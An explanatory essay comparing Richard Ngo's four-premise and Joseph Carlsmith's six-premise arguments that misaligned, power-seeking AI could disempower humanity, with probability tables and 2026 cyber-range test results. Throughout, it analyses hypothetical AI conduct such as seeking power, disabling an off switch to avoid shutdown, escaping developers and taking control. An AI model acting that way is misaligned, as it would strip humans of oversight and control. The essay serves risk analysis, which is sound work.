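# Ngo's four-premise and Carlsmith's six-premise arguments for AI risk, compared premise by premise

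## The second-species argument and its four premises

The second-species argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with human goals, could take control of humanity's future and leave humans as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Richard Ngo, who had worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, set it out in four premises in *AGI safety from first principles* (September 2020). Seven months later, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued for a similar conclusion in six premises and assigned a probability to each. Ngo recast his case in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), where he referred readers to these two reports for a detailed version of the abstract argument.

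The two arguments overlap a good deal, but they divide the case for AI risk into premises differently. A doubt about one of Ngo's premises may apply to two of Carlsmith's, or to none, which matters to anyone using that doubt to estimate the risk.

### Premises, probabilities and agents

A premise is a statement that, together with others, supports a conclusion. Numbering the premises lets two people who disagree about the conclusion find the step where their disagreement begins.

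Nobody can simply mark premises about the future as true or false, so the natural move is to give each a probability. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. If N1 to N4 stand for Ngo's four premises, the probability that all of them hold is

P(N1 and N2 and N3 and N4) = P(N1) × P(N2 | N1) × P(N3 | N1, N2) × P(N4 | N1, N2, N3).

The suppositions are easy to forget, and forgetting them can make the final estimate far too low. Someone might give a 20% chance that superintelligent AIs will arrive, and a 50% chance that they will pursue goals of their own if they do. Her chance for both is then 10%. If she forgets the supposition and estimates how likely it is that superintelligent AIs with their own goals will ever exist, she will also get 10%, which already includes her doubt about whether the AIs will exist at all. Multiplying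 this by 20% counts that doubt twice and gives 2%, which is five times too low.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed technical definition. When Daniel Filan asked Ngo for one in the 2022 podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the same general intelligence as humans. He conceded that nobody yet understands what that intelligence consists of. The standard definition of "agent" in AI is very broad and covers any entity that perceives and acts. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) applies it to thermostats and nations as well as robots. Ngo needs a narrower definition, in which an agent has goals of its own.

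Instrumental convergence is the claim that power, resources and self-preservation help with so many goals that capable agents tend to pursue them. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of a further, final goal. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The machine fails if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its off switch, even though no engineer gave it a survival instinct. Money and computing power are likewise useful for many goals. Ngo takes his version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and lists four instrumental goals: self-preservation, resource acquisition, technological development and self-improvement. He adds that the inference to dangerous behaviour works only for agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from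 pursuing these instrumental goals.

### From gorillas to machine learning

People compared machines to a rival species long before anyone could build a thinking machine. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Russell recounts, the opponents of machinery predict that humans will end up at least as far below their machines as animals are below humans. Alan Turing, who knew the book, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's story.

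Bostrom compared humans with gorillas. The Oxford Martin School's page for his *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate would likewise depend on machines with greater general intelligence. Russell later used "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains such machines.

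The comparison with gorillas is vivid but incomplete. As Ngo observes, humans displaced other species through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and the comparison doesn't show that a machine would have such a drive. Ngo was dissatisfied with existing attempts to fill this gap because he thought the early work had lost relevance to modern machine learning and the recent work was scattered and brief.

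Machine learning changes the problem because engineers no longer write a system's behaviour line by line. They choose how to score behaviour, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts a large network of artificial neurons to raise its score. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, the dangerous objectives are ones that humans put into the machine. Under machine learning, the designers can choose the score, but it is an open question what the trained system will pursue, if anything.

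Ngo set out to summarise other people's arguments but ended up making a case of his own. His report is about 15,000 words long and is written mainly for readers who know the basics of machine learning. It has a short introduction, a section for each of the four premises, and a short conclusion. Ngo meant it to cover AIs with quite different models and training methods, but he accepted that many of his arguments would no longer apply if the field moved away from machine learning entirely.

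### The wording and its qualifier

These are the premises as Ngo states them in his introduction:

- N1: "We'll build AIs which are much more intelligent than humans (i.e. superintelligent)."
- N2: "Those AIs will be autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals."
- N3: "Those goals will be misaligned with ours", by which Ngo means that the AIs will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by our standards and that come at the expense of our own goals.
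- N4: "The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future."

Each premise after N1 refers back to the one before it, with phrases like "those AIs", "those goals" and "such AIs", so a reader can only judge it by assuming the earlier ones hold. Ngo ranks his confidence in the premises, each conditional on the ones before it, but gives no numbers.

Ngo argues that "without a concerted effort to prevent it, there's a significant chance" that the premises hold. That chance has to apply to all four together. If each had only a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be below 1%, and Ngo warns against arguing that AI safety should stay a major priority at probabilities much lower than that.

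The other half of the qualifier limits Ngo's claim to what may happen if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. Someone who expects governments and companies to make that effort can accept his whole argument and still think the outcome unlikely. Ngo does not specify how much effort would count as concerted. He kept a similar condition in 2022, "without substantial action to prevent it", when he argued that AGIs will likely pursue goals that are very undesirable to humans.

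### N1: more intelligent than humans

Ngo starts from AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He distinguishes two ways a system can have this ability. Developers can optimise it separately for each task, or it can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training. N1 concerns a system of the second kind that is much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world. N1 covers only what the system could do, and Ngo leaves the question of its motives to N2.

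Russell doubts that there is a single scale on which a machine could be "more intelligent" than a person. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, for example, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes us. In the interview with Filan, Ngo answers a similar worry by citing a parody paper about the impossibility of "supersized" machines. Size also has several dimensions, such as height and weight, yet many machines are plainly bigger than people. The disagreement does little to weaken N1, since Russell himself expects that AI with fully general abilities would already far exceed humans in many areas.

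Ngo expects such systems mainly because of growth in computing power. He argues that over some decades it will become feasible to train neural networks with as much computation as a human brain uses, then as much as all living brains, then as much as all the brains in human history. Anyone who thinks general intelligence is unlikely at that point needs a specific reason to believe that neural networks are much less efficient than brains. He adds that neural networks have improved for some 70 years with more computation and relatively few major changes in method. This argument puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, which is enough to support a "significant chance" but not a confident forecast.

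Ngo argues that AGIs could advance from human level to far beyond it through interactions among many of them, because people can copy them cheaply, they can learn from one another, and they can work on their own successors. To illustrate the effect of speed, he imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, with both them and their computers running 1,000 times faster, doing 500 years of thinking in six months. Ngo admits that they would have trouble running physical experiments at that pace.

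### N2: agents with large-scale goals

Ngo worries mainly about AIs that seek power as a means to other goals, though he also allows for AIs that want power for its own sake and AIs that gain it without aiming at it, because humans hand it over. He therefore needs to say what it means for an AI to have a goal, and he finds the existing accounts of little help in predicting what AIs will do. One can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes treating a system as if it had goals whenever that helps to predict its behaviour, but this works only for someone who already knows which goals are likely. Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches for options scoring high on an objective it explicitly represents, but it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain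 explicitly represents.

In their place Ngo lists six abilities that together make up goal-directed agency.

| Trait | What a system with the trait does | What its absence might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a sophisticated picture of the world that leaves out the model itself |
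| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever works through one subproblem after another |
| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | An agent that keeps to certain rules whatever the outcome, as people often do |
| Scale | Responds, in its choices, to effects over large distances and long times | An agent that cares only about small-scale events and ignores the long term |
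| Coherence | Works as a unified whole towards the plan it judges best | A person in two minds, or a group of AIs with rival aims |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent that can carry out a plan but cannot rethink it |

Every trait comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo presents the list as a starting point and does not claim it is complete.

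Ngo raises his strongest objections to his own argument when he considers whether training will produce all six traits. He holds that high intelligence alone does not produce agency, which has to be selected for. The language models of 2020 could already answer a wide range of questions, and he could imagine their successors answering questions no human could while lacking every trait in the table. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that seem hardest to humans are often the easiest for AIs. If it applies here, building an AI that does scientific research might be easier than building one with desires.

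Two considerations count against this. First, a system in an open-ended environment will generally do better if it works out the long-term effects of its actions, so training there encourages agency, and competition with other agents may encourage it more strongly. The second consideration is economic and does not depend on which training method succeeds. If several methods can produce AGI, researchers will feel pressure to favour those that yield the most agentic systems, because an AI that can work out how to reach an assigned goal is more useful than one that needs training for every step.

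N2 also says that the AIs' goals will be large-scale. No training task lasts for decades or spans the world, so developers will not select directly for goals of that size. Ngo still expects AIs to develop them, because people try to influence the whole world, some of them over centuries, although evolution never rewarded anyone for caring about distant centuries. Developers will also want AIs to have larger-scale goals, since an AI that runs a company has to weigh consequences years ahead. One reader of the report connected this step with an objection by the researcher Ben Garfinkel to older arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel objected that those arguments showed at most that a majority of possible agents with large-scale goals would be dangerous, and left open whether anyone was likely to build such an agent. N2 is Ngo's attempt to show that someone is likely to, and it depends heavily on the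 example of humans. Ngo grants that his arguments about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, but he doubts that anyone knows how to reason about general intelligence without it.

### N3: misaligned goals

An agent with all six traits could still be harmless. Ngo notes that it might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans. N3 is therefore about the content of the agent's goals. Ngo's short justification is that human desires are complex and nuanced, and that our tools for shaping AIs' goals are inadequate.

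Researchers commonly distinguish two ways alignment can fail. In outer misalignment, the objective function, the formula that scores behaviour during training, rewards something other than what the designers want. Russell imagines a machine that is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans and does so through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In inner misalignment, the objective function may be fine, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn high scores during training. For example, an agent that always gained reward by accumulating resources might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible. Ngo thinks the likelihood of this depends on whether such instrumentally useful subgoals are present during training, and on how complex they are compared with the objective the designers chose.

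The division has limits, because it suggests that a correct formula exists and we only need to get the system to adopt it. Ngo proposes treating an objective function as a tool for shaping an agent's motivations rather than a specification of what we want. In reply to a reader's question, he describes an AI that is rewarded each time it solves a maths problem and never has an opportunity to seize resources during training. It may have learned to solve maths problems by any means possible, or to solve them by thinking. Both goals earn the same score, so the formula doesn't determine which one the AI has, and one could equally blame the formula or the learning.

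That example shows that designers cannot be sure of getting the goal they want. N3 is the stronger claim that misalignment happens by default, and it also requires that only a small share of possible goals are acceptable. One reply is that developers need not instil all of human values, since deference to humans would be enough and looks much simpler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, accepts that deference is probably simpler but thinks training on human examples is liable to miss it, because it is an "unnatural" shape for a mind. Ngo is not persuaded, because the argument relies on an intuitive sense of which shapes are natural for cognition, and he thinks researchers have yet to work that out.

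### N4: control of humanity's future

Ngo says explicitly that the argument is not complete once it has established that superintelligent agents would pursue goals we would reject. Modern scientific knowledge makes people far more capable than their stone-age ancestors, yet he very much doubts that one modern human, dropped into the Stone Age with only that knowledge, could take over the world. So N4 needs extra predictions about the transition from humans to AGIs as the most intelligent agents on Earth.

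The general case for N4 is that intelligence brings power through large-scale coordination and new technology, both of which helped humans dominate other species. If misaligned AGIs are much better at both than all humans and aligned AGIs combined, they should gain more and more of the world's resources, unless strong constraints stop them or they coordinate badly. Ngo also gives reasons to doubt N4. Taking over the world is very hard, people in power generally act when they see their position eroding, and a danger that looks unsolvable in the abstract may turn out to have solutions once it is concrete and people have strong incentives to find them.

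These general considerations do not settle the matter, and Ngo turns to four factors that will affect whether humans stay in control: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, constrained deployment strategies, and human political and economic coordination. The last factor overlaps with the qualifier on the whole argument, that there is no concerted effort to prevent the outcome. Close political cooperation against misaligned AI would be such an effort, so a reader who assumes from the start that there is none has already decided part of N4.

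## The power-seeking argument and its six premises

Ngo limited his claim to what may happen if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead estimated how likely a catastrophe is in the world as he expected it to develop, so he treated regulation, caution and attempts to fix problems as reasons for lower probabilities.

The power-seeking argument is that by 2070 people will be able to build capable AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Its next steps are that some of those agents will seek power in ways their designers did not intend, that humans will fail to stop them, and that nearly everyone will permanently lose power to AI systems. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the claims were right, but most of the reasoning does not depend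 on the date.

### What Carlsmith took from Ngo

Carlsmith writes that, of the existing overall analyses, his own is "probably most similar to" Ngo's. He thanks Ngo for input on earlier stages of the project and credits Ngo's report as a main source for his discussions of human feedback and general-purpose systems. He also credits a conversation with Ngo for the idea that the best way to automate many tasks may be to train agents with a broad picture of the world and then fine-tune them for each task. The two arguments are therefore not independent evidence, and someone already persuaded by Ngo should not become much more confident on learning that Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion.

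Carlsmith cites the second-species argument in the backdrop section of his introduction, where he argues that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He calls the comparison between species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. The objection he considers most important is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI.

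Carlsmith keeps the general worry but bases his premises on the idea that power is useful to almost any agent that makes plans, rather than on the comparison. He also relies less than some earlier writers on the possibility of AI capabilities escalating extremely fast, an AI repeatedly improving itself, or a single system coming to dominate the world.

### APS systems

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware". A system has to have all three properties to qualify.

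A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. One such set is enough, so an APS system need not be superintelligent, or even good at most things. Carlsmith set this threshold low on purpose, and he accepts that some systems that meet it would not be much of a threat even in large numbers. The low threshold makes C1 easier to satisfy and leaves more for the later premises to establish.

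A system does agentic planning when it uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carries them out. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies because it plans its moves with a model of the game. A thermostat does not, although it would count as an agent under Russell's broad definition. A system that only generates plans does not qualify either. A language model like GPT-3 might write an excellent business plan on request, but this is not agentic planning unless the model produces the plan to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith does not require the objectives to be long-term, constant or explicitly represented inside the system, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify.

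A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, this means it could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought that the self-driving cars of 2021 lacked it too.

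*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a related term, situational awareness, to mean that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or deployment. A system could know both and still poorly understand what it could do with more power.

An APS system can also consist of parts that are not themselves APS systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the programs is trying to run the company, but together they plan with strategic awareness. Developers could therefore build an APS system without building any single powerful agent.

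### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended, but the AI was pursuing the right objective, so its behaviour is not misaligned. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

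A fully aligned system would not behave in misaligned ways on any physically possible input. An input here is information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a text prompt. Direct tampering with the system's internals does not count, just as we don't expect a soldier's loyalty to survive arbitrary brain surgery. A practically aligned system meets the weaker standard of avoiding misaligned behaviour on all the inputs it will actually receive.

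An example Carlsmith borrows from Evan Hubinger shows the difference. Suppose engineers train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI might learn to look for green arrows. If every maze it is ever given has the arrow at the exit, the AI is practically aligned but not fully aligned, because it would head for the arrow in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else.

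The premises concern only misaligned behaviour that involves seeking power, which Carlsmith abbreviates to "PS". A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will receive, and fully PS-aligned if the same holds for every physically possible input. Designers can work towards practical PS-alignment by giving the system better objectives, so that it avoids misaligned power-seeking on more inputs, or by restricting where and how people use it, so that it receives a narrower range of inputs.

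Safety ultimately depends on practical PS-alignment, but that depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The same AI could be practically PS-aligned in a closed laboratory and practically PS-misaligned on the open internet. Carlsmith calls it an "extremely dangerous game" to rely on controlling powerful agents that would seize power if they had the chance.

### The wording of C1 to C6

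These are the premises as Carlsmith states them in his final chapter, with the longer ones partly paraphrased. All of them concern what will happen by 2070.

- C1: "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems."
- C2: "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems", given C1.
- C3: Given C1 and C2, APS systems that would prove practically PS-aligned after deployment will be "much harder" to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
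- C4: Given C1 to C3, some deployed APS systems will receive inputs on which they "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", for example by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
- C5: Given C1 to C4, some of this power-seeking will scale "to the point of permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity.
- C6: "This will constitute an existential catastrophe", given C1 to C5.

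C2 has "build and deploy" in Carlsmith's first chapter but only "build" in the final version. He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people will pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the only material available, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even if everybody would prefer fireproof ones. Similarly, C2 could be true even if customers don't care whether a product plans or understands power, as long as building an APS system is the cheapest way to make that product.

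C3 is a comparison because the difficulty of alignment does not by itself create danger. If engineers could not stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, Carlsmith would expect them to have trouble making profitable robots, rather than expect many cats to be killed, because an obviously misaligned system is not much use to anyone. The danger comes from systems that look useful and well-behaved but would later seek power, and it is greatest if these are much easier to build than systems that really are safe. C3 would be false if safe systems were fairly easy to build, or if they were very hard to build but dangerous systems that look attractive were about equally hard.

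A practically PS-misaligned system will, by definition, seek power in misaligned ways at some point if someone deploys it, so C4 adds to C3 only that people do deploy such systems and that the consequences are very large. In C5, Carlsmith means the combined effect of many systems, so no single AI has to take over the world. In C6, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, and it need not involve extinction.

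The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats this argument as a leading formulation of the case for AI risk, but he objects to its reliance on instrumental convergence, which he says underlies the leading arguments for both C3 and C4. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that an agent might seek some power without seeking nearly enough to disempower humanity. He thinks the argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would be catastrophic if they succeeded.

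The premises require less than this. C4 requires only that some of the deployed systems seek power, and C5 allows their efforts to add up to a catastrophe that none of them was aiming at. Thorstad's objection weakens the premises less than it weakens the reasons for expecting such systems at all. Carlsmith himself regards the link between problematic objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

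### The probabilities of April 2021

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. This table uses Thorstad's labels, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each row.

| Premise | Label | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| C2 | Incentives | 80% | 52% |
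| C3 | Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| C4 | Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| C5 | Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| C6 | Catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which makes it easier for a critic to examine them one at a time. But Carlsmith's probabilities are for the original, conditional premises, so it would be a mistake to multiply them as if they applied to the restated versions.

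Carlsmith based the 65% for C1 on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. One model he cites, by Ajeya Cotra, gives a probability above 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought a figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith assigned 80% to C2 because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks that people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do these tasks without adding up to an APS system. He distrusted his own intuitions here, since people have often been wrong when they predicted that an AI would need an ability just because humans use it for the same task.

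Carlsmith gave C3 only 40%, although he expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult. He found the difficulty of practical PS-alignment much harder to judge, since developers might make a lot of progress by penalising every visible attempt to seek power during training. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy, because ordinary testing should reveal many problems first.

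Carlsmith gave C4 a probability of 65%. If dangerous systems are tempting to use and much easier to build than safe ones, he expected less responsible developers to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. But he also expected a good number of warning shots, cases where people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking by comparatively weak systems. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost trillions of dollars. By the figures he cites, $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of the Chernobyl disaster.

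Carlsmith gave C5 a probability of 40% because damage on that scale is still very far from nearly everyone permanently losing power. Humanity might correct the problem in time, but he thought that a world in which C1 to C4 had already come true would be in a dire position. He gave C6 95% because he thought the unintended disempowerment of humans would very likely be catastrophic for the long-term future, though he admitted that he had not thought much about this premise.

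The two premises at 40% lower the total the most. If Carlsmith had been certain of both and kept the other four numbers the same, the total would have been about 32%. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as very tentative. He also checked the total against a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%.

Carlsmith also saw the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, a dangerous system might escape from its developers before anyone chose to deploy it, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like these.

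In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the individual premises, so readers cannot tell from it which ones he had changed his mind about. He later cut the report to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press book, as he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023).

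In November 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not tied to the six premises, so it does not directly update the earlier totals. Still, the six probabilities are best read as a record of what he believed in April 2021.

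### How the chapters line up with the premises

Carlsmith's report has six main chapters between the introduction and the probabilities, on timelines, incentives, alignment, deployment, correction and catastrophe. The chapters on timelines, incentives and catastrophe correspond to premises C1, C2 and C6, but the other three correspond only loosely to C3, C4 and C5.

The alignment chapter covers only half of the comparison in C3, how hard it is to build practically PS-aligned systems. The other half, whether dangerous systems would be attractive to deploy, depends largely on the deployment chapter. No premise is devoted solely to deployment, the point at which a system moves from development and testing into a position of real-world influence. The pressures that lead people to deploy unsafe systems affect both C3, which concerns whether such systems are tempting to deploy, and C4, which concerns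 systems people have actually deployed.

Correction also affects two premises, C4 and C5. Carlsmith uses the word to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from gaining or keeping that power. If people respond well to warning shots, the damage may never reach the level in C4. If they respond only after a trillion-dollar disaster, they may still prevent C5. Because C5 is conditional on C4, a reader judging C5 has to suppose that C4 has come true and that earlier efforts at correction were inadequate. A reader who is optimistic about correction might want to lower both probabilities, but she should count that failure as evidence against her optimism before she lowers the second.

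## Which premise corresponds to which

A reader who is optimistic about correction may want to lower Carlsmith's probabilities for both C4 and C5, but in Ngo's argument that optimism bears only on N4. Few of the other premises correspond any more closely. The table lists all ten, each with its nearest counterpart in the other argument.

Leaving the 2070 deadline aside, a match is close if someone who accepts one premise, and the premises before it, would have little reason to reject the other. It is partial if the two premises share a claim but at least one adds something important. It is absent if the other argument has no premise on the subject, even if its author discusses it elsewhere.

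| Premise | Nearest counterpart | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: superintelligent AIs | C1 | Partial | N1 sets a higher threshold and predicts that people will build the systems |
| N2: agents with large-scale goals | C1 | Partial | Both require planning, but C1 does not require large-scale goals |
| N3: misaligned goals | C3 | Partial | Both concern how hard it is to get the goals right, but C3 is a comparison |
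| N4: control of humanity's future | C5, by way of C4 | Close to C5, partial to C4 | N4 has the same end point as C5 and no separate stage like C4 |
| C1: APS systems feasible | N1 and part of N2 | Partial | C1 has a lower threshold, a date and a cost condition |
| C2: strong incentives | None | Absent | Ngo uses economic pressure only as a reason for N2 |
| C3: safe systems much harder to build | N3 | Partial | N3 leaves out whether dangerous systems look attractive to deploy |
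| C4: high-impact power-seeking | N4 | Partial | N4 includes the struggle for power but sets no level of damage |
| C5: permanent disempowerment | N4 | Close | In both, AIs end up with the power that humans now have |
| C6: existential catastrophe | None | Absent | Ngo treats the loss of control as the bad outcome |

Apart from the difference in thresholds, Ngo predicts in N1 that people will build the systems, while Carlsmith predicts in C1 only that they will be able to. A permanent and effective ban on advanced AI would make N1 false but could leave C1 true. Carlsmith moves from possible systems to real ones through C2 and then C4, which concerns deployed systems. Ngo's nearest equivalent to C2 is the economic pressure he cites in support of N2, but he assumes that alignment problems will not become serious until AGI is close.

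N2 and C1 overlap on about half of Ngo's six traits. Carlsmith's agentic planning corresponds to planning and consequentialism. His strategic awareness resembles Ngo's self-awareness but demands more, because the system must also understand what it could do with more power. C1 requires nothing like scale or coherence. Carlsmith even counts a system that plans only when given a task and otherwise has no objectives. Such a system could satisfy C1 but fall well short of N2.

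N3 concerns the goals that AIs end up with, whereas C3 concerns the options that developers have, so either can be true while the other is false. Suppose safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, but developers do the extra work and build only safe ones. C3 is then true and N3 is false. Now suppose both kinds are equally easy to build, and careless developers mostly build the dangerous ones. C3 is then false, but N3 is true because many of the AIs in use have misaligned goals.

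C4 covers an intermediate stage that has no separate premise in Ngo's argument. If AI systems caused several trillion dollars of damage in a bid for power and people then regained control, C4 would be true, but C5 and N4 would both be false.

### How capable the systems have to be

N1 requires superintelligence, but C1 requires only that a system outperform the best humans at one set of tasks that grant power, well enough to automate those tasks more or less fully. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", but does not require a system to meet it.

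Carlsmith describes his threshold as closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and doubts that any threshold is both. For a more precise standard, he would choose machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He did not build this into C1 because he thought the threats could arise without machines that capable.

The thresholds also differ in kind, since N1 concerns general skill at understanding new tasks, while C1 concerns performance, regardless of how the system acquired it. If a company trained one system only on hacking and another only on persuasion, and each outperformed the best humans at its task, each could meet the capability condition in C1, but neither would come close to meeting N1. Carlsmith objects in a footnote that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" makes it too easy to confuse a system's ability to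 learn tasks with its ability to perform them.

The low threshold matters again at C5. As Carlsmith points out, a system that far outperforms the best individual workers may still be no match for the best human organisations, especially those with advanced technology and well-behaved AI systems on their side. Anyone who reaches N4 has already granted that the AIs are superintelligent and have large-scale goals that conflict with ours, whereas reaching C5 requires granting much less about the systems themselves, although it does require granting that they have caused enormous damage.

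This helps explain what looks like a sharp disagreement. Ngo is most confident in N1, followed by N4, N3 and N2, in each case assuming the earlier premises. Carlsmith's probabilities for C4 and C5, which together cover roughly the same ground as N4, multiply to only 26%. Ngo may be imagining a more powerful AI, so his confidence in N4 doesn't show that he expects humans to resist less effectively.

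### The two thresholds in December 2026

AI systems of late 2026 come much closer to meeting the capability condition in C1 than to meeting N1. The clearest evidence on C1 concerns hacking, which Carlsmith lists among the tasks that bring power.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

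The designers of The Last Ones deliberately built in a route to success, but Zero Energy has no such route. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had been through a security review, so the models had to find a way in that nobody had planned. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

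For the test, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. That hardly affects C1, which is about what people can build, because safeguards change what a model will do more than what it can do. Two other limits matter more. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The best human hackers can break into networks while defenders are looking for them, and Zero Energy did not test whether the models can.

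Another set of tests suggests that some tasks are still too hard for the Astra models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

OpenAI has a threshold that resembles the hacking part of C1. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The threshold is about as demanding as Carlsmith's on automation, since it leaves no work for a human. But it is based on which targets a model can attack, so meeting it doesn't show how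 the model compares with the best people, which is C1's standard. Success on a cyber range doesn't show this either.

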